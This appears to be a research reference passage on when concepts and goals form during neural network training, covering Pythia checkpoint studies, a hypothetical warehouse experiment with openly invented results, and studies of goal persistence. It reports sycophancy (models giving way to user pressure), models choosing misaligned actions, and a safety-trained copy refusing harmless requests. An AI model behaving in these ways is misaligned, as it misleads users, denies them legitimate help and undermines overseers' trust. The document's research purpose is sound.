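Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, open language models trained for 143,000 steps. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word or word fragment appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

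Around step 1,000, the directions of most features also rotated by nearly 90 degrees. A probe trained on a late checkpoint could therefore miss a concept that an early checkpoint represents in a different direction.

This complicates the dates in *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025), which looked for concepts from academic subjects such as law, history and business in 25 checkpoints of a larger Pythia model, using detectors trained on the final one. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. Concepts from law showed some activity from the start, but those from history and business showed none until about step 10,000.

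The share of active concepts also fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the network may have been reorganising its features. If so, the detectors may show when a concept reached its final form, possibly well after the network first had it.

None of these dates shows when a network starts to use a concept. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, addressed this by estimating how much each feature helps a model choose the correct form of a verb. They estimated the effect of setting a feature to zero in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each, and compared the size of that effect across three checkpoints.

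In Pythia, one feature detected plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 2% came at the checkpoint after 1 billion words or word fragments of training, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. For a feature that detected "man", the shares were 52%, 1% and 46%. A network can therefore start using a feature, almost stop, and start again, so there may be no single point in training at which the concept begins to matter. Also, a model that uses a concept of people to choose between "is" and "are" isn't pursuing a goal that has to do with people.

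### Pressure from training

Training may act on a concept before a probe can read it well. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for this in 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they used a probe to find the directions in the activations that best encode a concept. They then measured how sensitive the loss was to tiny changes along those directions:

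$$\text{score} = \log_2 \frac{\text{share of squared gradient along the concept's directions}}{\text{share expected for the same number of random directions}}$$

Suppose a concept occupies 10 of 1,000 dimensions. Ten random directions would account for 1% of the squared gradient on average. If the concept's directions account for 4%, the score is 2. Because a probe can partly succeed by memorising words, Wang and colleagues subtracted the score for a control task in which each word has an arbitrary label. They call the difference Concept Energy. If the control scores 0.5, the Concept Energy is 1.5.

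The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's success for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. The highest peak came before that rise for 8 concepts in the smaller model and 7 in the larger one. The point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before it for only 4 concepts in each model. The evidence that sensitivity comes before readability is therefore much stronger for the start of the process than for the process as a whole.

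Concept Energy measures pressure from training, and a network can be under that pressure without having a goal. The training procedure calculates the gradient from outside the network, so the network doesn't need to represent the loss or aim to lower it. The loss may be sensitive to a direction because the network already relies on that direction, or because relying on it differently would lower the loss. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

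The 12 concepts are also linguistic, such as parts of speech, sentence structure, names, and how common a word is, and none is about oversight. To find when the concept of oversight forms, researchers using the same method would need many example texts, some in which someone is supervising the events described and some in which no one is. They would also need to control for words that reveal which kind of text it is.

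Wang and colleagues also compared when the smaller model developed a concept with when its behaviour changed. The probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 297, and Concept Energy peaked around step 357. They count these as the same time. The model's grammatical choices improved fastest only around step 1,414. This could mean that the concept came first, but the two-weight model produced a similar delay even though its concept and its use of the concept grew together.

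Researchers also need to find out when the tendency itself appears. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures, at 741 checkpoints (504 of them from pretraining), how far models give way to user pressure. The study separately marks checkpoints that fail a simple comprehension test. An experiment on goals would need a similar check, because an agent's choices can't reveal a preference between options it doesn't understand.

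### An experiment in the warehouse

To test whether an early proxy contributed to a later goal, experimenters would have to change the proxy and keep everything afterwards the same, because dates alone can't show this. The following design is original to this reference, and its results are invented.

Sixty agents first train in a simulated warehouse that contains no clerk. The counter and the amount of stock vary independently. Twenty agents earn reward for a high number on the counter and twenty for full shelves. The last twenty receive no reward and only learn to predict what they will observe, so they gain experience of the warehouse without being trained towards either goal.

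All sixty then go through identical training with a clerk present. When the shelves are full, the clerk raises the counter and nods, and the agent receives a reward. An agent would earn the same reward whether it pursued the number, the stock or the clerk's approval.

The final test gives no reward, and by then the agents have had time to learn that the counter is gone for good. The clerk now nods when the aisles are clear, and clear aisles leave less room for stock. The experimenters count the agents that do what the clerk approves of. Removing the counter matters because an agent might otherwise please the clerk only to raise the number.

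Suppose that, of the 20 agents that began with the counter, 16 seek approval, compared with 6 of the 20 that began with stock. If the early goals made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 4 of every 1,000 such experiments. The result would suggest that early training had a lasting effect. A result of 11 against 10 would give no evidence of one, although 20 runs per group are too few to rule out a small effect.

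The agents with no early reward show which early goal affected the later one. If 7 of them seek approval, starting with the counter probably made the later goal more likely. If 15 do, starting with the counter probably had little effect, and starting with stock made the later goal less likely.

A result of 11 against 10 could also mean that the later training erased everything. A similar worry came up when Hubinger proposed a related experiment in *Sticky goals* (2022). An agent first learns to build diamond houses in one area of Minecraft. Developers then lock it out of that area and alternate between rewarding it for collecting diamonds and letting it do what it likes without reward. The experiment is meant to show whether the agent still wants diamonds for houses or now wants them for their own sake.

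One commenter was willing to bet at odds of 10 to 1 that the agent would mostly not build houses. Another wanted separate evidence that something from the first stage, such as a skill, could survive the second. Otherwise the experiment couldn't show whether the goal in particular failed to last or everything from the first stage did. In the warehouse, experimenters could check whether agents still remember a route they learned only in the first phase.

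### Removing the early circuit

A gap between the groups would still not show that the early goal grew into the later one. Agents that began with the counter may have just spent more time near where the clerk later stood. To test this, the experimenters could find the circuit that makes these agents pursue the number and disable it in some runs before the clerk arrives. If the count falls from 16 to about 7, the later goal depended on that circuit; if it stays near 16, the trace left by the counter is outside it.

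The circuit may also help the agent see the counter, and an agent that can't see the counter will learn from the clerk differently. The experimenters should therefore also disable the circuit for reading the counter in agents that had no early reward. If approval-seeking falls just as much in those agents, the circuit probably mattered for perception and not as an early goal.

A network may also rebuild what the experimenters remove. In the setting of *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a model returns to its original reliance on a removed feature if training continues long enough. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes language models that learned a suppressed behaviour as soon as the experimenters allowed it. So the circuit would have to stay disabled throughout the second phase. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) provides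 a way to do this by holding chosen activations fixed while the network trains.

Even then, other parts of the network may compensate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from zebra finches, whose singing breaks down immediately when researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, but recovers after permanent damage to it. If approval-seeking survives the removal, the early circuit wasn't essential, but it might still have contributed before it was removed.

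### What each view predicts

Some of these predictions require extra measurements, such as probes for the clerk during the second phase.

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept comes first | Agents seek the clerk's approval only once something in the network distinguishes the clerk | Approval-seeking while nothing in the network varies with the clerk |
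| Goals and concepts form together | The concept of the clerk and the tendency to seek approval strengthen together, and groups with different early goals represent the clerk differently | Every group forms the same concept at the same time, whatever it pursues |
| A goal picks out its object by role | An agent that wants to please "whatever controls the counter" turns to the clerk once it learns who that is, without new rewards | It needs as much reward as an agent with no early goal |
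| Early goals are crude proxies | The later goal depends on what the second phase rewards | The same goal appears across very different second phases |

The concept-first view makes no prediction about the gap between 16 and 6, because it concerns only what must exist before a goal can form. The proxy view is compatible with either result, because the early goal should leave a trace if training refines the old circuit, but the groups should end up alike if training replaces it completely. Disabling the old circuit after the second phase would help tell these cases apart, since it should remove a refined goal but leave a replacement mostly intact.

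To test the role view, the experimenters could let some agents watch the clerk work the counter during a period without reward, then check whether those agents still care about the clerk after someone else takes over. An agent that wanted to please whoever controls the counter should turn to the new person. An agent that wanted only a high number might do the same, so the experimenters would also need a case in which pleasing that person lowers the number.

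A "dormant" goal could be a complete goal of seeking the clerk's approval. Such a goal should affect behaviour when the clerk first appears, but it can't if the agent has no concept of the clerk. "Dormant" could also describe a proxy that grows into the later goal. The gap of 16 to 6 would support the proxy account, but only for this kind of later training. The experimenters would have to repeat the second phase with different clerks, layouts and rewards before calling the growth reliable.

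### The closest published experiments

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment closest to this design. Their agents moved through mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape. They first trained twelve agents on one object each. They then further trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different object, which produced another 96 agents. In the main tests, an agent could choose between two objects and received no further training.

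The early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue things and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

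Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training adjusts those values until the rewarded object reaches a fixed total. In a simplified version, let that total be 4 and let colour and shape be equally easy to learn. Each stage then divides whatever is missing from the total equally between the object's two features:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
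|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, red is already worth 2 when training on red crosses begins. Only 2 more points are needed, so red and cross gain 1 each. The early goal affects the later one because it already supplies some of the points, which leaves fewer for later training to add.

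The order of the stages explained only a small part of the variation, though. The full model's average error was 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored order and 0.204 for one that ignored the first stage. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, although the large number of related sequences partly makes up for this.

Brown and Young's experiment shows that an early goal can last and influence what an agent learns next. It doesn't show a goal becoming one about something the agent previously couldn't represent, because colours and shapes were visible from the start. They also didn't remove the circuits behind the early goals.

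Experiments on language models suggest that early training can affect a model in ways that don't show in its behaviour until it is trained further. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained copies of a partly trained model on different texts at the end of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful requests with criticism of unsafe answers. After identical training in following instructions, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. Lu and colleagues then trained both to favour the more helpful of two answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

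The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests. The safety text had to come last, because the protection largely disappeared when web text followed it. This was a difference in how well a habit survived further training, which doesn't imply that the model had a dormant goal of being safe. In the warehouse, a gap of 16 to 6 could likewise arise because the early phase made some habits easier to change than others.

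An early tendency can even have the opposite effect later. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave, then tested them on questions with one aligned and one misaligned action. Before later training, extra stories about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%, and extra stories about aligned AI reduced it to 9%.

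All the models then received the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the extra aligned stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. But the model that had read the extra misaligned stories now did better than the baseline too. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. This counts against the assumption that an early misaligned tendency will reliably grow, but only for multiple-choice answers, which measure goals indirectly.

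Other designs test for effects of early training that later training has hidden. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares models trained on safe answers from the beginning with models trained first on harmful answers and then on safe ones. It matches the models on final behaviour, then examines their internal activity and how they respond to renewed harmful training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes to train a language model in two environments, in both orders, and count how many exposures it takes to reverse what the model learned first. Faster relearning would show that something had survived, but this could be a skill or knowledge. To show that it was a goal, experimenters would have to give the model a chance to pursue it before any relearning began.
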